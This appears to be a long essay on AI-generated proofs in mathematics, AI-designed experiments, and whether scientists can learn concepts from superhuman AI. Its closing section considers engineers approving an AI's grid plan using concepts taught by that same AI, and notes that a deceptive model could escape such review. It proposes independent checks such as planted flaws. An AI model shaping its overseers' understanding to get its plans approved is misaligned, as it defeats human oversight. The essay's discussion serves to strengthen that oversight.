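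The pair has five coefficients, but the map needs only three inputs. Tao removes one coefficient with a condition that also keeps the roots apart, and another by restricting which cubics are allowed. He then has to show that what remains is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. He verifies by calculation that it is, given the right restriction, but wrote that he had no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for it.

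In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen used simple properties of the map to explain which terms it contains, but not their coefficients. Tao's construction produces the coefficients. When he wrote, however, the conjecture was still open in two dimensions.

### The quasi-Riemann hypothesis and OpenAI's other results

The most important result in OpenAI's October release was a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis in which the real parts of all the zeros are below some fixed number less than 1. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that most consequences of the full hypothesis already follow from the weaker version.

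Radziwiłł, Alexander Dunn and other number theorists were soon working through the proof, and by 19 October they could describe what kind of argument it was. Dunn called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas", according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). Mathematicians had long expected that such a proof would need new concepts. Radziwiłł and Dunn had an advantage in understanding it because they had helped to develop techniques it used.

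Few of the other papers received such attention. Chaim Goodman-Strauss found new ideas in one about a three-dimensional tile, but thought it needlessly hard to read. Mihalis Dafermos, an expert on the mathematics of black holes, said that several papers in his area were too vague to count as proofs. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto suggested treating the whole release as "raw data". If one expert needed two weeks to understand each paper, the remaining 719 would take about 28 years of expert time.

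### Fluids

The Euler and Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, the first without friction and the second with it. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can break down after a finite time, for example by reaching infinite speed somewhere. In a post on 3 September, Tao (2026) warned that a solution produced mainly by AI might spoil the problem as a source of further ideas. He thought the answer would change little in practical work such as weather prediction, so most of the problem's value lay in what mathematicians would learn while solving it.

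OpenAI announced a solution for Navier–Stokes five days later. At about the same time, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster released a proof that the Euler equations can break down if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. AI had contributed a lot, but Buckmaster could explain the key ideas to Tao over the phone (Tao 2026). The ideas built on Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa's strategy of repeatedly adding small, rapidly varying waves to a flow. The slower motion amplifies each wave exponentially until that wave dominates the flow, and then one adds the next.

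By 20 November Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu had a readable proof that solutions of the Euler equations can break down without any outside force. Alpöge and Buckmaster also had a proof for the Navier–Stokes equations. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, judged its strategy clear but its write-up unfinished. The strategy was to construct an approximate solution that breaks down, using a computer, and then prove that an exact solution lies close to it, which was one of the routes experts had expected. Tao's fear had come only partly true, because human mathematicians who knew the field were reworking the proofs.

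### The Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on the same day, 20 November. He had worked on it with Claude and released it only as Lean code, about 17 million lines in 175,187 files. A written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, which he considered unreadable.

Andrew Sutherland of MIT had compiled all the files by 16:43 UTC that day. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that an independent checker had accepted the complete proof by 19:06, after running for 28 minutes. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day. Mathematicians thus accepted this proof in about a day, while Mochizuki's has gone fourteen years without such acceptance. But *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

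People could use the theorem immediately because many earlier results had assumed it or its generalized form, which Alpöge also proved. One of these results is a test for prime numbers. If a whole number n is not prime, the generalized hypothesis guarantees that trying the numbers up to 2(ln n)² will show this. For a 100-digit number, that means about 106,000 trials. Mathematicians already had a test that needs no unproved assumption, but they could now rely on this one too, without understanding any of Alpöge's proof.

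Mathematicians quickly understood the outline of the proof. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide by Bartosz Naskręcki, divides it into one hard estimate and two well-understood steps. The estimate shows that a certain combination of weighted prime counts, each minus its expected value, never rises much above √x for x between Y and Y^(3/2), for arbitrarily large values of Y. Roughly speaking, a zero with real part 0.7 would make the counts deviate from their expected values by about x^0.7. At x = 10²⁰ that is 10¹⁴, ten thousand times the limit, so no such zero can exist. Zeros come in pairs mirrored across real part ½, so ruling out those above ½ also rules out those below.

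The estimate relies on theta lifts, a known way of turning one kind of highly symmetric function into another. The proof chains together about √x of them, or about ten billion when x = 10²⁰. Alpöge credited Claude with suggesting a chain of this length.

Mathematicians then tried to shorten and explain the proof, mostly with the help of AI:

| Date | Progress |
|---|---|
| 21–22 November | Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo publishes a guide, which grows from 164 to 265 pages in a day |
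| 25 November | Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, with Claude, rewrite the code in about 300,000 lines, or 76,000 in a compact edition |
| By 30 November | Jimmie Adriazola produces a 73-page account, and the company Axiom extends the method to other number systems, assuming three published theorems |
| 2 December | Olga Holtz publishes a short derivation |

None of this yet explains the hard estimate. Rubinstein's guide reduces it to thirteen hypotheses and proves none of them outright, as Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, makes clear. Holtz (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, needs an average taken only at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81 and so on, but also leaves the key arithmetic bound unproved. So far people have mainly digested the parts closest to what number theorists already knew. On 4 December, mathematicians were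 still "trying to make sense of it", according to Forshaw (2026), in *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*

One idea has already proved useful by itself. In a footnote to his announcement, Alpöge suggested a new proof of Pierre Deligne's theorem about an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis for finite number systems. Zhang (2026) wrote the proof out in detail in *On an elementary proof of Weil II*. Mathematicians already had three proofs of this theorem, so they can compare the new argument with familiar ones.

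### Experiments designed by AI

Physicists have met the same problem in designing experiments. In 2016 Mario Krenn, then in Vienna, was studying the output of MELVIN, a program he had written to combine lasers, crystals and other standard parts into new quantum experiments. One design produced a complicated entangled state of several photons, and Krenn at first thought the program had a bug. He eventually recognized that the design used a trick from the early 1990s, in which the paths of photons from different crystals overlap so that nobody can tell which crystal produced them.

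Krenn and his colleagues then found a way to draw such experiments as graphs, which let Krenn explain the design, extend it and say where it fails. Each point in the graph is a photon path, and each line between two points is a crystal that emits photons in pairs. All the detectors click together only if the lines for the crystals that emitted photons cover every point exactly once. Four points, a, b, c and d, allow three such pairings: ab with cd, ac with bd, and ad with bc. If nothing reveals which pairing occurred, the photons end up in a combination of all three. A theorem about graphs rules out the same three-way state for six photons unless unwanted contributions cancel or the experiment uses extra photons.

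He has had less success with gravitational-wave detectors, which use lasers to measure minute changes in distance. In *Digital Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2025), Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari presented 50 designs by a program called Urania that outperformed the best human designs in simulations. They recognized known techniques in some designs but could not explain others, and they published the collection for other physicists to study. The simulations use accepted physics, so physicists have good reason to believe the predicted performance. Without an explanation, though, it is hard to know which parts of a design an engineer could safely leave out.

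### When has someone solved a problem?

Twenty-five Fields Medalists, including Tao, published a statement called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* on 11 September. They accepted that AI can solve major problems, but said that solving problems is only a proxy for understanding, which is the real goal. They thought AI companies were harming mathematics by using famous problems as benchmarks.

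Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, explains how mathematicians can now have a proof without understanding it. He divides problem solving into five stages: finding a proof, verifying it, explaining it clearly, getting other mathematicians to digest and accept it, and working it into the standard theory. Tao considers the last stage the most valuable, because that is where mathematicians give a result "its right proof rather than its first proof". People used to learn a great deal while finding a proof, so a proof was good evidence of understanding. AI greatly speeds up finding and verifying proofs, but the later stages depend on people.

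Better writing by AI would not entirely solve this. Tao argues that a proof can be too polished. Human authors tend to show where they struggled, with an apology or an unusually careful lemma, so readers know where to slow down. He suggests that nobody should publish a result, even one a computer has verified, unless its authors can give a clear, expert-level talk on it.

By that test, Alpöge's proof was not ready in November, since he wrote that he had not yet mastered much of the mathematics around it. The rule would give authors a reason to finish digesting their proofs. But it is better for deciding what journals should print than what mathematicians should believe, because a verified theorem is safe to use before its proof is fully digested.

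In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) deny that AI really solved the Navier–Stokes problem. They distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible one, which gives people ideas they can grasp and reuse. In their view, a real solution needs a proof that is both, and OpenAI supplied only an answer.

A 940-page proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, made public on the same day as Alpöge's, shows why checking the logic matters. Masullo wrote his proof without AI, and experts could read it, but it failed, while Alpöge's proof was correct despite being unreadable. About ninety people and their AI agents translated Masullo's proof into Lean, found 293 statements that were false as printed, and showed that the argument rested on a step equivalent to the hypothesis itself.

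Whether to call an unintelligible proof a "solution" is partly a question of wording, but the choice affects what mathematicians get credit for. In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) proposes giving new and compelling explanations the kind of academic credit that proofs of open problems have received. Rubinstein and Holtz could then earn credit for the months of work that remain.

People also disagree about what that work will turn up. Zador, in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, says that the Riemann proof needed no new kind of mathematics, as far as mathematicians can yet tell, and compares Claude's approach to a chess computer's brute-force search. Zador is not a mathematician, but Dunn's verdict on the quasi-Riemann proof supports this view. The Lean and Mathlib communities, however, expect mathematicians to find new ideas in Alpöge's proof. Alpöge thinks the difficulty of the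 argument is a sign that mathematicians still lack the right concepts, and expects shorter arguments to follow.

The evidence so far favours Zador's view, since every proof that people have understood combines ideas they already had. But those proofs may have been the easiest to understand. If the Riemann proof contains a new concept, it is probably in the thirteen hypotheses that Rubinstein's guide leaves unproved.

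## How far does the history carry over to learning from superhuman AI?

No community has yet had to accept a radically new conceptual framework from a machine. *Quo Vadis?* (2026), an August survey of AI in science, concluded that AI had made no discovery comparable to the great changes of the past. Mathematicians have since received much bigger results from AI, but the proofs they have understood combine ideas they already had. Any forecast therefore depends on whether learning from a superhuman AI would resemble learning from Lobachevsky, Hess or Schrödinger.

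### Reasons for optimism

Most experts who encountered a successful new framework during their careers came to accept it. American geologists gave up the idea of fixed continents far faster than retirements could have replaced the people who held it, and older Go professionals made most of the gains that younger ones did. If people could accept only the ideas they grew up with, a field could absorb only about one new framework per generation.

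Most of the delay usually came in the waiting phase, and a good teacher might have removed much of it. For example, most of the material for Beltrami's disc existed decades before he published it. An AI system that knew the published literature might have made the connection at once, then explained the result in French to a geometer and in German to a physiologist.

A teacher can also answer questions, which a paper cannot. Readers of difficult work, such as the team checking Mochizuki's theory, often can't tell whether they have found a gap or missed something. In *The Dialectical Theorem* (Koberda and Kontorovich, 2026), a conversation between two mathematicians, Kontorovich grants that AI is probably already a more knowledgeable and patient teacher than any person. Go players in 2016 had to guess AlphaGo's reasons, but Dharna and colleagues point out that newer models can explain their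 actions in English.

Kuhn thought that a person could learn another framework like a second language, provided the two vocabularies mostly agreed. A language model should meet this condition because it has learned from so much human writing. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) argues that once an AI system has formulated an alien hypothesis, scientists can evaluate it and make it part of human science. That seems right for a hypothesis in existing terms. A new framework would also change some of the terms, so scientists would first have to learn those from the system.

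### Proposals for teaching machine concepts

Researchers in interpretability, the study of how AI systems produce their outputs, usually inspect a model's internal parts. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the model should instead help people understand it through conversation. It would track what the user knows, offer explanations without being asked, and adjust them as the user learns. The paper borrows an idea from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who held that people learn most from tasks they can do with help but not yet alone.

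Kim and her colleagues give the example of a version of AlphaZero that can talk. It might detect that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with long-term positional play. It could then set puzzles for that weakness, name the new idea and answer questions about it. The grandmasters in the AlphaZero experiment had only puzzles and solutions. The researchers have not tested their proposal and expect testing to be hard, because each learner's replies change the lesson.

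In a related proposal, *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people should coin words for machine concepts because old words can mislead. For example, when researchers found a unit in a network whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative, they called it the "sentiment neuron", although the machine's concept probably differs from ours. One could describe the machine's concept at length in ordinary words, but people can't think easily with a concept that takes a paragraph to mention. Hewitt and his colleagues accept that naming a concept is only a first step towards understanding it.

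*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) tested part of this idea. The researchers added one new word to a model's vocabulary and adjusted only the numbers that represent it, until requests containing the word produced a chosen kind of answer. They then asked the model what the word meant. Across seven simple concepts, the new words produced on average 92 per cent of the intended change in the model's answers. Replacing each word with the model's own long definition of it still produced 83 per cent.

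But a definition that works on a model may mean nothing to a person. The model gave "lack" as one synonym for a word that stood for single-sentence answers. Asking it for "a lack answer" cut its average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the same request cut the median reply of a different Google model from 37 sentences to 4. An English speaker would not guess that "lack" means "brief". The experiment also does not show that a model can teach anyone a new idea, because the seven concepts came from people.

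The computer scientist Donald Michie proposed a stricter test in 1988. In his terms, a machine learns weakly if it improves its own performance, and strongly if it also expresses what it has learned in symbols that people can read. Learning is ultra-strong if the machine's explanations improve human performance. Researchers now measure this on new problems:

effect = average score after studying the explanation − average score after studying examples alone.

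In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) wants to judge AI scientists by whether researchers can use a machine's discovery to make predictions, design experiments or solve problems they could not solve before.

Machine explanations sometimes fail this test badly. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (*Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, 2020) used rules learned by a program to teach people a disguised version of noughts and crosses. One rule was to move so that you have two pairs and your opponent has none, where a pair is two marks in a line whose third square is empty. The opponent can block only one pair, so you win next turn. A player who knows the rule can count pairs instead of imagining every reply. People learned more from short, easily applied explanations than from studying examples alone. But those given an explanation too complex to hold in mind or carry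 out did worse than people given none.

Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, had language models write the explanations. The 144 participants had to choose the first test for finding a faulty part in a circuit. The best test splits the suspect parts in half. With eight suspect parts, a 4–4 split yields one bit of information, while a 1–7 split yields 0.54 bits on average. Some participants studied the models' explanations, some studied short ones by experts, and the rest had only examples and feedback. The three groups did about equally well. An exploratory analysis suggested that the experts' explanations helped people who had started well, but the models' did not.

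Those models are old, and newer ones may teach better. But other AI systems had rated the models' explanations highly, so a good rating from an AI judge did not guarantee that people would learn.

### Reasons for doubt

People came up with every framework in the earlier cases. Lobachevsky and Bolyai both worked out non-Euclidean geometry without being taught it, so other people could presumably learn it. The history cannot include a concept that no human could understand, because nobody would have come up with it.

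*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls such ideas "alien concepts". It also states the opposite conjecture, explanatory optimism, that people can understand everything important about how such a machine behaves, given enough time, good explanations and aids to memory. The physicist David Deutsch holds a similar view. The argument is an analogy with computers. Any general-purpose computer can run another's programs if it has enough time and memory, and perhaps any mind capable of explanation can likewise follow any other mind's explanations, though nobody has proved this.

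Even if the conjecture is true, "enough time" could be longer than a career. A mathematician who read 20 pages of the original Riemann proof every working day would need about 50 years to finish it. Researchers greatly shortened the code within a week, so the length of a first proof is a poor guide to how hard its ideas are. But some proofs may have no version short enough to follow.

According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026), Mario Krenn, who designs physics experiments with AI, expects computers to produce physics solutions, probably quite soon, that physicists cannot understand. He calls this the "dystopia of future science" and finds it unacceptable, because he thinks the goal of physics is to understand everything from first principles. He hopes that tools, possibly AI tools, can break such solutions into manageable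 pieces. That would help, although a physicist might understand every piece and still not see why the whole works.

New concepts might also arrive faster than a community can absorb them. On average,

frameworks being learned at once = new frameworks per year × years each takes to spread.

Suppose one new framework arrived in geology every year and each took four years to spread, as plate tectonics did in the United States. Geologists would always be learning four frameworks at once. If AI teachers cut the time to two years but AI researchers produced five frameworks a year, geologists would be learning ten at once. Specialists could divide ordinary results among themselves, but a framework changes the concepts that a whole field uses, and each one may depend on the one before. In Nautilus' *Science After Super Intelligence* (2026), Christopher Kempes and David Krakauer compare the situation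 to meeting an alien civilization, and suggest that learning what it knows might take generations. So far, however, AI has produced many new results but not many new frameworks.

People may also stop trying to understand. Mathematicians once had to follow a proof to be confident it was correct, but a computer can now check it for them. Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, imagine an oracle that gives correct answers without reasons. They think people should use its answers, much as doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without fully understanding how it worked. But scientists who only ever did this would lose the skills they need to challenge an answer or carry on without the oracle.

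Scientists already rely on experts whose work they cannot follow. Heidari and Mohseni reply that somebody in the community does understand that work, and colleagues can question that person and hold them to account. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) notes that people can establish trust in a method without knowing how it works. That supports using an unexplained result but does not explain it. Scientists still feel pressure to understand such results. Mathematicians, for example, began writing guides to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis almost as soon as a computer had checked it. But the Riemann hypothesis was the most famous problem in mathematics, and few of OpenAI's other results have received nearly as much attention.

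In *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, the sociologist Harry Collins doubts that AI could originate a new framework. He argues that language belongs to groups, and that scientists invent new terms together when they face something unforeseen. In chess, Go and much of molecular biology, everyone agrees on the objects and the rules, so a computer can succeed by calculating. At the frontier, scientists must first agree on what counts as data. The BACON program of the 1980s supposedly rediscovered Kepler's laws, but it started with data that already fitted them, whereas Kepler had to separate the pattern from the noise.

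If Collins is right, superhuman AI will extend existing frameworks, but people will have to create new ones. His argument is weaker for systems that run experiments and talk with scientists every day, because they may join the community he describes. It is more convincing about how scientists would learn from AI, since private AI tutors might teach each of them a slightly different version of a concept. New terms spread further when authors use them consistently, so scientists would still have to agree on a common vocabulary.

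People who learn a new concept usually keep the old intuition, which can still mislead trained scientists when they have to answer quickly. Someone who has to approve an AI's actions every few seconds may therefore fall back on ideas that the new concept was meant to replace, even if they could correct their first impression given a week to examine a proposal.

### Which delays would AI change?

The table lists the main causes of delay in the earlier cases, with the likely effect of AI on each.

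| Stage | What caused delay in the past | Likely effect of AI on the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting phase | Obscure writing, or no model in familiar terms | Shorter |
| Waiting phase | Confidence in an old framework that still worked | Little change |
| Waiting phase | Too little attention from experts | Longer for most ideas |
| Spreading phase | Time needed to retrain | Shorter |
| Spreading phase | Risk to careers | Slightly shorter |
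| Assent | Slow or disputed checking | Much shorter for proofs, less so for claims about nature |
| Working use | Difficult methods | Shorter for those who practise, but fewer people may do so |
| Understanding | No explanation that experts could follow or agree on | Uncertain, possibly longer |

The evidence for a shorter wait comes mainly from mathematics. Lobachevsky waited 37 years for serious attention, while a long guide to the Riemann proof appeared within two days, and AI helped with much of the later work. But mathematicians were already eager to understand the proof. American geologists in the 1920s understood Wegener's argument and thought he was wrong, so a clearer explanation probably would not have persuaded them.

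AI could help in such cases by suggesting hypotheses and tests. It might have suggested to Le Pichon, for example, that seawater was carrying heat away from the sea floor. King points out that scientists usually consider only a few hypotheses at a time, while a machine can keep track of many and choose experiments that distinguish between them. Even with that help, someone would still have had to send a ship across the South Pacific to collect data.

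Experts' attention could become scarcer relative to the number of results. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) warns that systems designed to work within existing frameworks may produce a flood of small advances while changes of framework become rarer. If experts can study 100 results a year and one in 1,000 contains a new framework, they will find one about every ten years. If AI produces ten times as many results but no more frameworks, they will find one about every hundred years, unless something helps them choose what to read. AI could choose for them, but *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes a risk of "cognitive monoculture", in which research becomes too uniform and scientists overlook promising directions. If most fields relied on a few similar models, an idea that one model missed might get no support elsewhere.

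Go gives the best evidence that AI can speed up retraining, since professionals changed their openings soon after programs began to show their analysis. But Go players have to learn because they compete without a program's help, while a physicist can leave a calculation to the machine. Physicists in the 1920s came to understand quantum mechanics partly by applying it to one problem after another. If AI solved all those problems first, newcomers would lose both the practice and the early successes that drew people in. They could still work through the problems as exercises, as chess players do, but they would need another reason to do so.

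AI would change the risk to careers less, because careers depend on colleagues. A junior scientist could at least explore a disreputable idea with an AI tutor before mentioning it to anyone. Kontorovich expects most people to still want human teachers, and cites how unpopular online lessons were during the COVID pandemic. Koberda is less sure, because even reluctant people might come to feel better understood by an AI than by their friends.

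The clearest change is in how a community can come to accept a claim. Mathematicians could accept the Riemann proof because a computer had checked it, but a proof checker can't settle empirical questions such as the age of the ocean floor. The evidence that people can learn to understand an AI's ideas is much weaker. The study of chess grandmasters had no control group, and the language models' lessons on circuits gave no measurable benefit. Science also has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles, according to Newsroom America's summary. Mathematics may be an exception, since an AI could set exercises and a computer could check the answers. But exercises may not be enough, since physicists have had excellent teachers and plenty of exercises for a century and still disagree about what quantum mechanics means.

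### Judging a plan through concepts the AI has taught

Suppose an AI system proposes a new way to run a national power grid. It justifies the plan with a new concept of stability, which it has taught to the engineers who must approve the plan. The engineers can follow the argument, apply the concept to new cases and explain it to others, but everything they know about the concept comes from the system whose plan they are judging. If the concept leaves out some way the grid can fail, their understanding will leave it out too.

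Heidari and Mohseni argue that a check must not depend entirely on the system being checked. An AI that has been accurate so far may fail in a new domain, or may not share our aims. Kim and colleagues concede that their conversational method may miss important behaviour in a deceptive model, and that inspecting a model's internals may be better when the stakes are high.

Scientists' resistance to new ideas used to screen out some errors as well as delay good ideas. Suppose again that five of 100 radical proposals are correct. Cautious experts might accept four of the five correct ones and five of the 95 wrong ones, so 44 per cent of what they accept is right. If an AI teacher made every proposal more persuasive, they might accept all five correct ones and 19 wrong ones, and only 21 per cent would be right. If the teacher instead helped them tell good proposals from bad, they might accept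 all five correct ones and only two wrong ones, and 71 per cent would be right. Experts would accept good ideas sooner with either teacher, so they could not tell which kind they had from the speed of acceptance.

Feedback may determine whether a person and an AI do better together than either does alone. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 74 studies of people working with AI. They compared each combined result with the better of the two results that the person and the AI achieved alone. When people saw the AI's explanations but never learned the right answers, the combination did worse by 0.31 standard deviations. When they also learned the right answers, it did better by 0.3, although that estimate is uncertain and the true effect could be zero. These comparisons are between different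 studies, none of which varied feedback experimentally. They still give a reason for concern, because people who must approve a plan before anyone tries it have explanations but no outcomes.

The engineers could get some feedback by testing the concept on past blackouts whose causes they had established independently. They could also ask the AI to predict the plan's consequences in terms they already used, so that engineers who had not learned the new concept could check the predictions. Beltrami's disc and the magnetic stripes both let doubters check a new theory this way. Asking for such predictions would slow approval, and some good plans might not translate well into the old terms.

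Reviewers could also borrow Robert Wood's trick of secretly removing the prism from the N-ray apparatus. Someone independent of the AI could plant a serious flaw in a copy of the plan and see whether the engineers notice it. If they approve the damaged plan as readily as the original, they have learned to agree with the AI but not to judge its work. If they find the flaw, that is good evidence that they can catch flaws of that kind, but they could still miss a danger that nobody outside the AI had thought to test for.
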